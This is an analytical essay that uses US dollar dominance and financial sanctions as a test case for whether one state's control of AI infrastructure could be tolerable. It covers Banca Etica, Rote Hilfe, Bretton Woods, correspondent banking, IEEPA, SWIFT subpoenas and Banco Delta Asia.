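# Dollar power and financial sanctions as a precedent for accepted domination between states, and what it implies for control of AI

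## The argument from the dollar and the terms it needs

The United States can shut foreign banks, companies and governments out of payments in dollars, yet most states still use the dollar. In August 2026 the US government put Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that runs email and websites for activists, on a sanctions list as a terrorist organisation. Banca Etica, an Italian bank, suspended the account the collective had held there since 2018 because it feared that American companies would otherwise stop handling its customers' cards and their payments outside the eurozone. Riemens (2026) circulated the bank's explanation in English in *Statement by Banca Etica regarding the forced closure of the Autistici/Inventati account*.

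Episodes like this one invite an argument about artificial intelligence. If states already live under the financial domination of one country and put up with it, then one country's control of AI infrastructure (the chips, data centres, cloud services and models on which the use of advanced AI depends) would be nothing new in kind. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The financial leverage of the United States over other states is domination.
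2. Those states tolerate it.
3. What states tolerate is tolerable.
4. One state's control of AI infrastructure would be similar in the respects that matter.
5. So such control is no greater objection to one state's supremacy in AI than dollar leverage is to the present order.

This argument is a reconstruction. No author seems to defend all five steps, and those who accept some of them mostly use them to reach other conclusions. Banca Etica and FEBEA, the federation of European ethical banks to which it belongs, both object to dollar leverage, for example. Banca Etica comes close to calling it domination, arguing that banking systems depend on each other so heavily that American sanctions in effect bind European banks too. FEBEA has likewise complained that sanctions with no legal force in the European Union still create "a climate of uncertainty and over-compliance".

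The German finance ministry offers better evidence for the claim that states tolerate the leverage. According to *EU blocking regulation does not protect against politically motivated debanking* (2026), the ministry told members of parliament that American sanctions have legal effect only within American jurisdiction, but that European banks with links to that jurisdiction may have business reasons to observe them. This answer suggests that the government has decided to tolerate the situation, though the ministry did not say so. Neither the banks nor the ministry said that whatever states tolerate is tolerable, and none of them drew a conclusion about AI.

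### What kind of evidence each step needs

Whether dollar leverage is domination (step 1) depends partly on how domination is defined. Once the definition is fixed, the answer depends on which orders the US government can issue, what a bank or a country would lose by doing without the dollar, and whether anyone subject to an order can stop or amend it. These are questions of law and practice, and the evidence includes sanctions notices, court rulings and the behaviour of banks.

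Whether states tolerate it (step 2) depends on whether, over the years, their governments protest, pass laws against American sanctions or pay for other ways of moving money, and on how much they are prepared to spend. They clearly keep using the dollar, but that has too many possible explanations to prove much.

Step 3, that what states tolerate is tolerable, is a moral claim, so evidence of how states behave cannot establish it. People have tolerated many things they would have been right to refuse. Anyone who relies on this step needs to explain why toleration carries moral weight, and in particular why a government's toleration should count for the people it governs.

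Assessing the likeness between the dollar and AI (step 4) requires comparing them technically and economically, for example by how quickly a country could replace a currency, a chip supplier or a model, and what a cut-off would do to it in the meantime. The history for AI is short, since the United States first closed off foreign access to a leading model only in June 2026.

The conclusion (step 5) needs no evidence of its own, but it is easy to misread. If control of AI is similar to dollar leverage in the respects that matter, then either both are tolerable or neither is. Someone who finds dollar leverage intolerable would therefore conclude that control of AI is intolerable too. The similarity supports a defence of AI control only when combined with the claim that a thing is tolerable because it is tolerated.

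### Primary and secondary sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. People often speak of being "on the OFAC list", and Banca Etica used that phrase.

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons, such as American citizens, companies and banks, and to transactions that touch the United States. An American bank may not run an account for a listed organisation, and a foreign bank may not send a payment for that organisation through New York. Banks settle most large dollar payments on the books of banks in the United States, so a sale between two companies with no other connection to the country can fall under primary sanctions because they priced it in dollars.

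Secondary sanctions are penalties that the United States threatens against foreigners for dealing with a target, even if those dealings have no connection to the United States. Banca Etica said it feared this kind of penalty, even though the case involved an Italian association keeping euros at an Italian bank. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trump's axe and Italian group blocked from the network*, anyone in the world who managed the collective's internet domains or supplied it with financial services had until 25 September to cut ties.

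The difference matters for the argument because primary sanctions look like a government regulating its own banks and territory, as every government does, while secondary sanctions put pressure on foreign banks. In the German finance ministry's view, those banks remain legally free to ignore secondary sanctions but comply because they could lose something American that they cannot easily replace. If a small country announced the same penalties, hardly any bank would respond.

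### Domination without interference

Domination means being subject to another party's power to interfere in one's choices, with no effective control over how that party uses it. This is domination even if the other party never uses the power.

The usual illustration is a slave whose master, perhaps from kindness or laziness, goes for years without giving him an order or a blow. The slave still does everything with the master's permission, and both of them know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived this old republican idea against Isaiah Berlin, who had popularized the view that liberty is the absence of interference. Pettit and Skinner's followers, the neorepublicans, think Berlin's view gets slavery wrong because it implies that the slave of an idle master has a good deal of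 liberty. On their view, a free person is protected against interference even if others come to want to interfere.

Frank Lovett, another neorepublican, illustrates the point with employers. A boss's power to dismiss workers at will is part of the structure of the relationship, while any actual dismissal is only an outcome. Lovett concludes that self-restraint by the powerful does not even reduce domination, and Pettit similarly asks for checks from outside. By this reasoning, an American promise to sanction only real terrorists would not make Europe's banks any less dominated, unless the banks or their governments could hold Washington to it. Other philosophers reply that a power nobody uses, or tries to use, is not domination.

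Several things resemble domination without being the same:

- *Interference* is the act itself. On Pettit's account it includes taking an option away, swapping it for a worse one, or deceiving someone about it. If a vandal slashes the tyre of your bicycle, you can still ride it, but only after a repair. Interference can happen without domination: a court that fines a bank interferes with it, but the bank can appeal and voters can change the law.
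- *Coercion* is pressure by threat. The bank may keep the client or drop the client, as before, except that keeping the client now carries a penalty. Domination can exist before anybody has threatened anything.
- *Influence* works on what people want or believe, by argument, example or a good offer, and leaves their other options as they were.
- *Inequality* is a difference in wealth or strength. A rich country may have no means whatever of closing a poor country's banks. It is not even clear that domination requires inequality. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers, each at the other's mercy, and takes them to dominate one another, which others dispute.

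Many theorists also treat domination as unjust by definition. The argument from the dollar cannot use the word in that sense. If dollar leverage were unjust by definition, tolerance of it could hardly make it acceptable, and the first and third steps would conflict regardless of the evidence about sanctions. The definition therefore has to describe a kind of power and leave open how bad it is.

### A three-part test

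A definition this broad needs narrowing, because almost anybody can interfere with somebody. Keith Dowding points out that some group of other people could always stop you from doing whatever you are about to do. If that were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, and a complaint of domination would be worthless. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

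One way to keep the term useful is to require three things:

- **Dependence with a high exit cost.** The exit cost is what a state or firm loses by ceasing to rely on a system that another state controls.
- **A capacity to interfere.** The controlling state must be able to cut off, degrade or penalise use of the system. Whether it has done so is a separate matter.
- **No effective control by those subject to it.** They have no vote, veto, court or dependable penalty that constrains how the controlling state uses its power. A chance to complain does not count.

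Each of these comes in degrees, so domination does as well.

Taken at face value, Banca Etica's description of its position meets all three conditions. Its cards ran on what it described as a virtual monopoly of American operators, and its payments outside the eurozone almost always needed an American intermediary. The bank believed that losing both would endanger its survival and the accounts of its other 130,000 customers and members. The United States had the means to cut off both. As for control, the bank asked the Italian banking associations and the economy ministry whether there was any safe way to keep the account open, and complained that neither Italian nor European institutions had given guidance on how a bank could protect itself. The bank had just suspended a sympathetic client, so it had an interest in describing the danger as overwhelming, and its statement offers no evidence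 that Washington had threatened it in particular. But the test concerns what the United States could do, so it doesn't require a specific threat.

On 20 November 2026 the Court of Pisa ordered the bank to reopen the account, and the bank said it would not appeal, according to Keep the Internet free's *AI ODV wins court case vs Banca Etica* (2026), a notice from the collective's side of the dispute. (The "AI" in that title is the collective's initials, not artificial intelligence.) The EU's highest court had already ruled in June that an American listing alone does not justify refusing someone an account, as Reuters reported in *Being on US sanctions list not sufficient to refuse EU bank account*. A bank may still weigh the listing as one factor in judging the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board (2026) noted in its summary. European courts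 therefore have some control over European banks but none over OFAC, so a bank that obeys them still risks a response from the United States.

The case also concerns a bank, while the argument is about states. Italy does not depend on American payment services in the same way, or to the same degree, as one small Italian bank does. A state that cannot shield its banks may still have other ways to push back. The case therefore only makes the first step plausible.

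### When nobody gives the order

Domination can also be structural, arising from rules, markets or networks. Third parties often carry it out, and they need not intend to dominate anyone. Nineteenth-century labour republicans had something like this in mind when they said that a worker without land or tools must work for some boss, even if no particular boss has power over him yet.

A German case is a financial example. In November 2025 the United States added a group to its terrorism lists under the name "Antifa Ost". Neither Germany nor the European Union followed. A month later the savings bank in Göttingen gave notice that it was ending its business with Rote Hilfe, an association of about 18,500 members that helps people facing prosecution to get a lawyer. Germany has not banned Rote Hilfe, and it is on no German or EU sanctions list. But it had appealed for donations in connection with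 the Antifa Ost prosecutions, and the savings bank can make international payments only through a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank with the necessary access. The savings bank told the regional court that this other bank might see a link to a listed group and stop doing business with it. On that account, no American official had to ask for anything or even know that the savings bank existed.

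In Landgericht Göttingen's *Urteil 4 O 396/25* (2026), the regional court ordered the savings bank to keep the account open for the time being. It held that any economic harm from a foreign state's market power or technical infrastructure could not justify closing the account. It added that the bank had offered only fears and no concrete evidence that its correspondent bank would act. Monroy (2026), in *Red Aid once again fends off debanking after US sanctions*, reported that a higher court rejected the bank's appeal in September and that the regional court confirmed the result in the main proceedings in October.

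This makes the Göttingen case better evidence of overcompliance, the refusal of lawful business for fear of sanctions, than of American pressure as such. The savings bank also cited an inquiry from the German financial regulator, worries about its reputation, and daily checks on the account that it said took up 30 per cent of a full-time post. It is hard to say how much of the decision was due to the American list. Pettit and Lovett would add that if anyone dominates here, it is the United States, acting through the network, and that the network itself dominates nobody.

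### Toleration

To tolerate a power is to put up with it when one could resist but would lose something by doing so. This differs from consenting, which means agreeing to the power, and from having no alternative, which leaves nothing to decide. The three can look alike from outside, because in each case payments keep going through New York.

Banca Etica suspended the account and condemned the listing in the same statement, so it clearly did not consent. If keeping the account would have ruined it, it had no alternative; otherwise, it tolerated the power. GLS Bank, another German bank that had given notice to Rote Hilfe, is easier to classify. *EU blocking regulation does not protect against politically motivated debanking* recounts that it withdrew the closure after public pressure. This suggests that it could have resisted from the start but at first preferred not to.

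For states, the same question reveals some tension between the first two steps of the argument. Dollar leverage is domination only if leaving the dollar is very costly. States tolerate that leverage only if they could resist it at a cost they might conceivably accept. Both can be true, since a cost can be high without being prohibitive. But the higher the cost of leaving, the weaker the evidence that a state that stays finds the leverage tolerable.

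## How dollar payments came to run through New York, 1944–2001

A savings bank in Göttingen has reason to fear losing access to American banks only because so much of the world's business is done in dollars and large dollar payments mostly settle through accounts at American institutions. The dollar's dominance began with an agreement between governments in 1944. Payments became concentrated in New York later, with much less planning.

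### From gold to credit

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a postwar monetary system. John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, had proposed an international clearing union with its own unit of account, the bancor. The American side preferred a system built on national currencies, and it had more bargaining power because the United States held most of the world's monetary gold. Under the agreement, other governments fixed their exchange rates against the dollar, and the United States exchanged dollars for gold at $35 an ounce when foreign central banks asked. To hold its rate steady, a central bank had to buy and sell its own currency for dollars, so it needed a reserve of dollars.

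A market for dollars held outside the United States, which the Bretton Woods agreement had not provided for, appeared in London in the 1950s. Dollars deposited at banks outside the United States, in Europe or elsewhere, are called eurodollars, a name unrelated to the euro. Banks in London could pay more interest on deposits than American rules allowed banks in the United States to pay. Soviet banks also preferred to keep their dollars in Europe, where they thought Washington was less likely to freeze them. From 1963 the US government taxed American purchases of foreign securities to keep dollars at home, which sent still more foreign borrowers to London.

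By then foreigners held more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold. On 15 August 1971, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the major currencies floated against each other. Central banks had lost their legal reason for holding dollars but kept holding them.

Credit is a large part of the explanation. In the 1970s, oil exporters deposited their dollar earnings with international banks, which lent the money on, notably to Latin American governments. When the peso falls, a borrower that owes dollars but earns pesos has to spend more of its income on its debt. Phenomenal World's *The Class Politics of the Dollar System* (2020) describes central banks in emerging economies stockpiling dollar assets, mostly US government debt, as insurance against this danger. Borrowing in dollars thus led central banks to buy dollar reserves, which sent money back into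 American markets.

Once most traders use a currency, others have reason to use it too. Someone who wants to change Chilean pesos into Thai baht will usually find it cheaper to go through dollars, because many people trade each currency for dollars and few swap pesos for baht directly. In its survey *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the dollar was on one side of 89.2 per cent of all foreign-exchange trades, compared with 28.9 per cent for the euro and 8.5 per cent for the Chinese renminbi. (The shares add up to 200 per cent because every trade involves two currencies.) The ten most traded currency pairs all include the dollar.

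Palley (2022), in *Theorizing dollar hegemony, Part 1*, collected figures on how widely the dollar was used internationally. In 2000 the United States produced 31 per cent of world output, but the dollar made up 71 per cent of foreign-exchange reserves, 57 per cent of banks' cross-border claims and 73 per cent of foreign-currency debt. Between 1999 and 2019, exporters in the Asia-Pacific region invoiced an average of 74 per cent of their sales in dollars. The figure for Europe was only 23 per cent because exporters there mostly used the euro. The dollar's share of reserves has fallen since 2000 but remains far above America's share of world output.

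### How much of this the United States designed

The economist Palley thinks that the dollar's dominance rests on American power. In his account, it was based on American manufacturing and trade from 1946 to 1971 and, after a decade of distress, has been based on American financial markets since 1980. Military and political power supported the dollar in both periods, and the dollar's position added to that power. He says that economists who explain the dollar by the free choices of traders and investors are "both always right and always misleading", because the choices are real but people make them within a structure that states have set up.

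Phenomenal World's essay attributes the dollar's role mainly to the private interests of financial elites in many countries, who wanted to move capital freely and found that the dollar suited them. China's central bank, for example, accumulated dollars without orders from Washington. Chinese households received a low share of national income and so consumed little, the country saved more than it could use at home, and only the United States had markets large enough to absorb the surplus. According to the essay, the arrangement may not even benefit the United States as a whole, because foreign demand for dollar assets raises the exchange rate and hurts American manufacturers.

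The two accounts agree more than they appear to. Palley accepts that other countries contributed to the dollar's dominance through their own policies, and the essay accepts that the United States gets two geopolitical advantages from that dominance: the power to impose sanctions, and the power to decide which foreign central banks can borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve in a crisis, through arrangements called swap lines.

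American officials designed the 1944 arrangement, but events in the 1960s and 1970s suggest that they did not plan the offshore dollar market that banks built on top of it. That market grew despite American taxes meant to keep dollars at home. Officials could have tried to restrict it, but the swap lines that the Federal Reserve began to set up in the 1960s helped to support it. In 1971 the United States stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, which had been the central promise of its system, yet it kept most of the system's benefits because holders of dollars had no comparable alternative. Today the design is more deliberate. The Federal Reserve (2025) plans to keep its main payment service open 22 hours a day, six days a week, from 2028 or 2029, and gives support for the dollar's role in global commerce as one of its reasons.

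None of this history shows that the United States promoted the dollar so that it could cut people off from it. A government that built up dollar reserves in 1965 accepted some exposure to American monetary policy, but it had much less reason to think that it was also accepting American control over whom its banks could pay.

### One payment from Germany to Dubai

Suppose a German engineering firm owes a supplier in Dubai 10 million dollars. Neither company is American, and the goods never pass through the United States.

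The firm's bank in Germany cannot send dollars directly to the supplier's bank in Dubai, because neither bank has an account with the other. But the German bank has a correspondent account at one New York bank, Bank A, and the Dubai bank has one at another, Bank B. The Federal Reserve's *Cross-Border Payments Overview*, based on an assessment in late 2019, found that this arrangement, known as correspondent banking, was still the most common one for payments between countries.

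The German bank first sends Bank A a message over SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. The message identifies the firm and the supplier and asks Bank A to take 10 million dollars from the German bank's account and pass it to Bank B, for the Dubai bank and its customer. If everyone agrees to proceed, the payment consists of these entries:

| Whose account | On whose books | Change | Where |
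|---|---|---|---|
| German firm | German bank | −$10 million | Germany |
| German bank | Bank A | −$10 million | United States |
| Bank A | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | −$10 million | United States |
| Bank B | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | +$10 million | United States |
| Dubai bank | Bank B | +$10 million | United States |
| Supplier | Dubai bank | +$10 million | Dubai |

The SWIFT message does not appear in the table because it changes nobody's balance. It is a request, like a letter to one's bank. If the German bank has too little in its account, or if Bank A refuses, the supplier gets no money even though the message arrived. A bank without SWIFT could in principle send its instructions by telex or telephone, slowly and with more errors, as long as it had a correspondent willing to act on them. Without a correspondent, it couldn't make the payment even if it had SWIFT.

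The two middle entries assume that Bank A uses Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's service for large payments, which began in 1918 as a telegraph network between the regional Reserve Banks. As the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* explains, the sending bank instructs a Reserve Bank to debit its account there and credit the receiving bank's. Each payment settles individually and becomes final, meaning nobody can recall it, once the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank's account or notifies that bank of the payment. Bank A therefore has to carry out any legal checks before it sends the money.

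Bank A could instead use CHIPS, which a company called The Clearing House owns and runs for a small group of large banks. CHIPS reduces the cash its members need by setting payments off against each other. If Bank B owes Bank A 9 million dollars on behalf of other customers, CHIPS can settle both payments by moving only 1 million. The banks fund these movements with money they hold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When CHIPS started in 1970, it settled payments the next morning. It moved to same-day settlement in 1981, and since 2001 it has been able to settle during the day (Badev, Clark and colleagues, 2021, *Fedwire Funds Service*).

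If the German and Dubai banks both use Bank A, then Bank A can move the money from one account to the other without Fedwire or CHIPS. If the German bank has a branch in New York, the branch can take Bank A's place, since American branches of foreign banks may hold accounts at the Federal Reserve. In both cases the payment still settles in the United States. A dollar payment can settle elsewhere if both customers use the same foreign bank, which can record the transfer on its own books, or if it goes through one of a few local dollar clearing systems, such as the one Hong Kong opened in 2000. But a bank that runs short of dollars in such a system must generally get more from someone with an account in New York.

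This also explains why the offshore market never became independent of the United States. A bank in London can create a dollar deposit by making a loan, without American permission. But that deposit is only a promise to pay dollars, and when the customer wants to pay someone at another bank, the London bank normally has to send the payment through New York. The consequences became clear in June 1974, when German regulators closed a German bank, Herstatt, after several banks had paid it Deutschmarks in currency trades but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped payments from its account, and the other banks were left waiting for their dollars.

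### Where American law applies

US law first applies at Bank A's debit. Bank A is a US person, so primary sanctions bind it wherever its customers are. It checks the names in the message against OFAC's lists. If the supplier is on a list that requires a freeze, Bank A must put the 10 million dollars into a blocked account, and neither the firm nor the supplier can have it without an OFAC licence. If a sanction forbids the transaction but does not require a freeze, Bank A sends the money back.

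Bank B has the same duties before it credits the Dubai bank, so it may stop a payment that Bank A let through. The transfer from Bank A to Bank B, by Fedwire or CHIPS, also takes place under American law.

The entries in Germany and Dubai fall under local law, and SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the message under Belgian and European law. But primary sanctions can still reach the German bank, because since 2007 it has been an offence under American law to cause someone else to violate them. A German bank that hides the supplier's name to get the payment past Bank A can therefore be penalised.

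The German firm could avoid all of this by paying in euros, if the supplier agreed. But the supplier may well refuse, because its costs and debts are in dollars, or in UAE dirhams, which have a fixed exchange rate with the dollar.

### The volume and the few banks that handle it

Fedwire settles more than $4.7 trillion on an average day, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services in July 2025. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* gives a daily average of $2.01 trillion for CHIPS in 2025 and $2.21 trillion for 2026 up to April. Both totals include payments between Americans, so they overstate what foreigners send through New York. SWIFT's data are a better measure of the dollar's international use, and they show that dollar payments make up more than half of international payments (Federal Reserve 2026).

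A payment of $10 million is large even for Fedwire. The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was about $18,000. Badev and colleagues found that payments above $1 million made up about a tenth of all payments and almost 98 per cent of their total value.

For sanctions, the number of banks that handle dollar payments matters more than the number of dollars they move. CHIPS had 52 participants in 2011 and has 42 now. Fedwire has thousands, but Badev and colleagues found that the ten accounts that sent the most made up, on average, 65 per cent of its daily value between 2004 and 2020. Worldwide, the network of correspondent banks shrank by about 30 per cent in the decade to 2022. The US government can therefore control dollar payments by requiring a few dozen large banks to check them, rather than watching every bank in the world. All of these large banks need its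 licence to operate in the United States.

### The emergency powers act of 1977

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress passed in 1977 to restrain the president. Since 1933, presidents had used a First World War law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to control foreign transactions in peacetime, under emergencies that never expired. Congress limited that law to wartime and wrote the 1977 act to cover emergencies outside wartime.

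The new act lets a president regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange transactions and bank payments in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and freeze their property. It applies to people and property under American jurisdiction. In the Dubai payment, the act covers Bank A, Bank B and the 10 million dollars while the money is on American books.

The act sets several limits:

- The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad.
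- The president must consult Congress beforehand where possible, and report to it every six months.
- The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.
- The powers do not cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value or, since later amendments, books, films and other information. Donations of food, clothing and medicine are also exempt, though the president can override that exemption.
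- The president could originally freeze foreign property but not confiscate it. In October 2001 Congress allowed confiscation when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under attack.

In practice, the first three have restrained presidents very little. President Carter declared the first emergency under the act in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. His successors have renewed that emergency year after year. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but it changed the law after the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and overriding that veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Courts have generally left it to the president to decide what counts as a threat, but they do limit the kinds of measure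 he can take under the act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, though the ruling left the powers over payments intact.

The United States also controls all of these limits. A bank in Dubai can petition OFAC or sue in an American court, but it has no vote in Congress, and its own government has no role in the procedure.

Carter's freeze included dollars that Iran had deposited with the European branches of American banks, which raised the question of whether the United States controlled dollars held in London. An English court answered part of that question in 1987. President Reagan had frozen Libyan assets the year before, and Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to pay out $131 million that a Libyan state bank held at its London branch. Bankers Trust argued that a sum of that size could only move through New York, where paying it would be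 illegal. The court held that English law governed the account and that the Libyan bank could demand its money in cash. The judgment protected the London deposit, but cash would be useless for ordinary trade, and the Libyan bank still had no way to make payments through New York.

### SWIFT and the neutral utility

The banks that founded SWIFT were also trying to avoid depending on an American company. In the early 1970s, banks sent most international instructions by telex, and clerks had to retype and decode them. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, wanted its correspondents to adopt its own electronic system. Instead, 239 banks from 15 countries set up SWIFT in Belgium in 1973 as a shared network, which carried its first messages in 1977.

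SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by the banks that use it. They elect its board and hold shares roughly in proportion to their use of the network. Like any Belgian company, it is directly bound by European Union regulations. American sanctions orders do not bind it in the same way, although American banks are among its owners and one of its operating centres was in Virginia.

Central banks have overseen SWIFT jointly since 1998. The National Bank of Belgium leads the group, which includes the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. They aimed to keep the network secure and reliable, because a failure could have stopped payments across the world. SWIFT was not a bank and held no deposits, so the overseers lacked a bank regulator's powers and relied mainly on persuasion. They were not responsible for deciding which countries could use the network.

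In the 1990s, most bankers and officials reasonably thought of SWIFT, CHIPS and Fedwire as neutral utilities. The networks charged published prices, took members from rival countries and carried payments regardless of their purpose. The United States had frozen the assets of Iran, Libya and Iraq, but it had not tried to shut a whole country's banks out of SWIFT. The central bankers who wrote the rules for payment systems were mainly worried about another bank failure like Herstatt's, or a computer failure. In January 2001 their committee at the Bank for International Settlements published ten core principles for important payment systems. They covered legal certainty, credit risk, prompt settlement and reliable technology, and the ninth called for "fair and open access". None dealt with the possibility that a government might use such a system against the banks that depended on it.

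## Dollar access becomes a sanction, 2001–2012

Eight months after central bankers published those principles, the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the US Treasury a new use for payment systems. SWIFT had copies of most international payment instructions, and the Treasury began by reading them to trace terrorists' money. Over the next decade it also learned to deny foreign banks access to dollars, a power it used most heavily against Iran.

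### Subpoenas for SWIFT's records

In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks (Farrell and Newman, *Weaponized Interdependence*, 2019).

The Treasury was harder to refuse. SWIFT kept a copy of every message for 124 days at each of its two operating centres, one in Europe and one in Virginia, so even an instruction from a bank in Milan to a bank in Munich was stored where American law applied. From late 2001 the Treasury served the Virginia centre with administrative subpoenas, which an official can issue without going to a judge. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, only a senior Treasury official reviewed these subpoenas.

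The subpoenas covered messages in bulk, for whole countries and periods of up to several weeks. SWIFT copied the messages into what it called a "black box", which the US government owned and the Treasury searched. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, recorded in its *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that SWIFT had complied with 64 subpoenas by November 2006. SWIFT was carrying about 12 million messages a day, almost two-thirds of them for Europe. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said the government had searched the data "tens of thousands" of times.

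Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Swift replied in *Compliance with subpoenas is legal, limited, targeted, protected, audited and overseen* that the Treasury could search only for people with an identified link to terrorism, and that auditors reviewed every search. Swift had told its board and the central banks that oversaw it, but not its 7,800 users. The central banks had considered the subpoenas outside their competence, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). The commission concluded that Swift had made serious errors under European law. The Working Party called the situation illegal and held that private audits could not replace an independent supervisor.

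European governments mostly wanted to keep the programme and add safeguards. Belgium's prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, accepted that investigators needed to look at personal data but wanted more privacy guarantees from Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. In 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written promises about how it would use the data. In December 2008 the Belgian commission decided that SWIFT had complied with Belgian law after all, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. European governments also benefited from the searches, having received about 1,400 leads from the United States since 2002.

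Then SWIFT moved the data. On 1 January 2010 it opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages between European banks in Virginia. The Treasury lost a large part of its supply, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2010) explained, and now it needed European consent. The European Parliament refused in February. A revised agreement took effect in August, and its terms appear in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010):

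- The Treasury may use the data only against terrorism and its financing.
- Each request must be as narrow as possible and must leave out payments within the single euro payments area.
- Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request. Once Europol approves it, the request is binding in Europe too.
- The Treasury must delete data it has not extracted in a search within five years.

Europeans thus gained some control over how the United States used the data, but that control was limited. Europol receives leads from the programme, so it has an interest in approving requests. The Treasury could also subpoena any data that remained in Virginia without Europol's approval.

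### Why networks have hubs, and what a state can do with one

Farrell and Newman use SWIFT as one of two main examples in a general theory. They start from the finding that, in networks of banks, computers or people, a few members tend to end up with far more connections than the rest. One reason is that newcomers are somewhat more likely to connect to a member that already has many connections. A messaging service also becomes more useful with each bank that joins, and one central system costs less to run than thousands of separate links. The best-connected members also learn more from their traffic, which attracts others. SWIFT grew from about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 in more than 200 countries and territories by 2016. A bank gains little by leaving such a network by itself, so a rival has to persuade a great many banks to move at once.

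Businesses usually build hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can see what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also deny others passage or penalise them for using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

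Both effects depend on two conditions. The state needs jurisdiction over the hub, either because the hub is on its territory or because its law binds the hub's owner. It also needs institutions that can use that jurisdiction, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records or order a disconnection. SWIFT's move in 2010 illustrates the first condition. SWIFT was as central as before and the Treasury had the same powers, but many of the messages were no longer on American soil. Farrell and Newman use the internet to illustrate the second condition. The United States had jurisdiction over many of its hubs and collected a great deal of information from them, but had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

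Farrell and Newman's theory contradicts an older view, associated with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to even out over time. SWIFT's history fits Farrell and Newman's theory better. But they present their two cases only as a test of whether the theory is plausible, and two networks that became centralised can't show how many others will. They also exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers from the theory.

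### The run on Banco Delta Asia

In 2005, the Treasury used section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau. Congress had passed the act a few weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Section 311 lets the Treasury Secretary impose special measures on a foreign bank with only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that it is a "primary money laundering concern". The Secretary must consult other departments and the bank regulators but makes the decision, and has delegated the power to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)* (2020) lists five possible measures. Four require American banks to keep or report more information, and the fifth can forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for the foreign bank.

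On 15 September 2005 the U.S. Treasury proposed the fifth measure against Banco Delta Asia, a family-owned bank with eight branches. In *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*, it accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years and of helping to circulate counterfeit dollars.

The proposal did not yet require American banks to do anything, but customers withdrew $133 million of Banco Delta Asia's $390 million in deposits within six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea*. Hong Kong's regulator appointed an outside manager for the bank's subsidiary there the day after the announcement, according to the notice *Actions taken to protect depositors* (2005). Macau's government took over the bank and froze about 50 North Korean accounts holding some $25 million. Reuters reported that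 international banks had largely cut the bank off from dollar business before the Treasury finalized its rule.

Banks the Treasury had not named also reacted. In December 2005 the Treasury advised financial institutions worldwide to guard against North Korean business, and Levey travelled to several countries to repeat the message. By April 2006 at least two dozen institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, according to *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia* by NCNK, an American group that favours engagement with the country. Nigel Cowie, who ran a bank in Pyongyang mainly for foreign residents, said a lot of legitimate business had suffered.

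The Treasury said it was protecting American banks, not sanctioning North Korea. The North Koreans called it a sanction and boycotted the talks on their nuclear programme. Banco Delta Asia's chairman, Stanley Au, disputed the accusations. In *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd*, Au (2007) put North Korean business at about 7 per cent of the bank's revenue. The Treasury had described these clients as a significant part of the bank's business, and Au had reason to play them down. He also said that American agents had encouraged him in 1994 to keep taking North Korean cash, because he cooperated with them and another bank might not. David Green, who worked in Macau for the auditing firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had picked a bank "that everybody could afford to lose".

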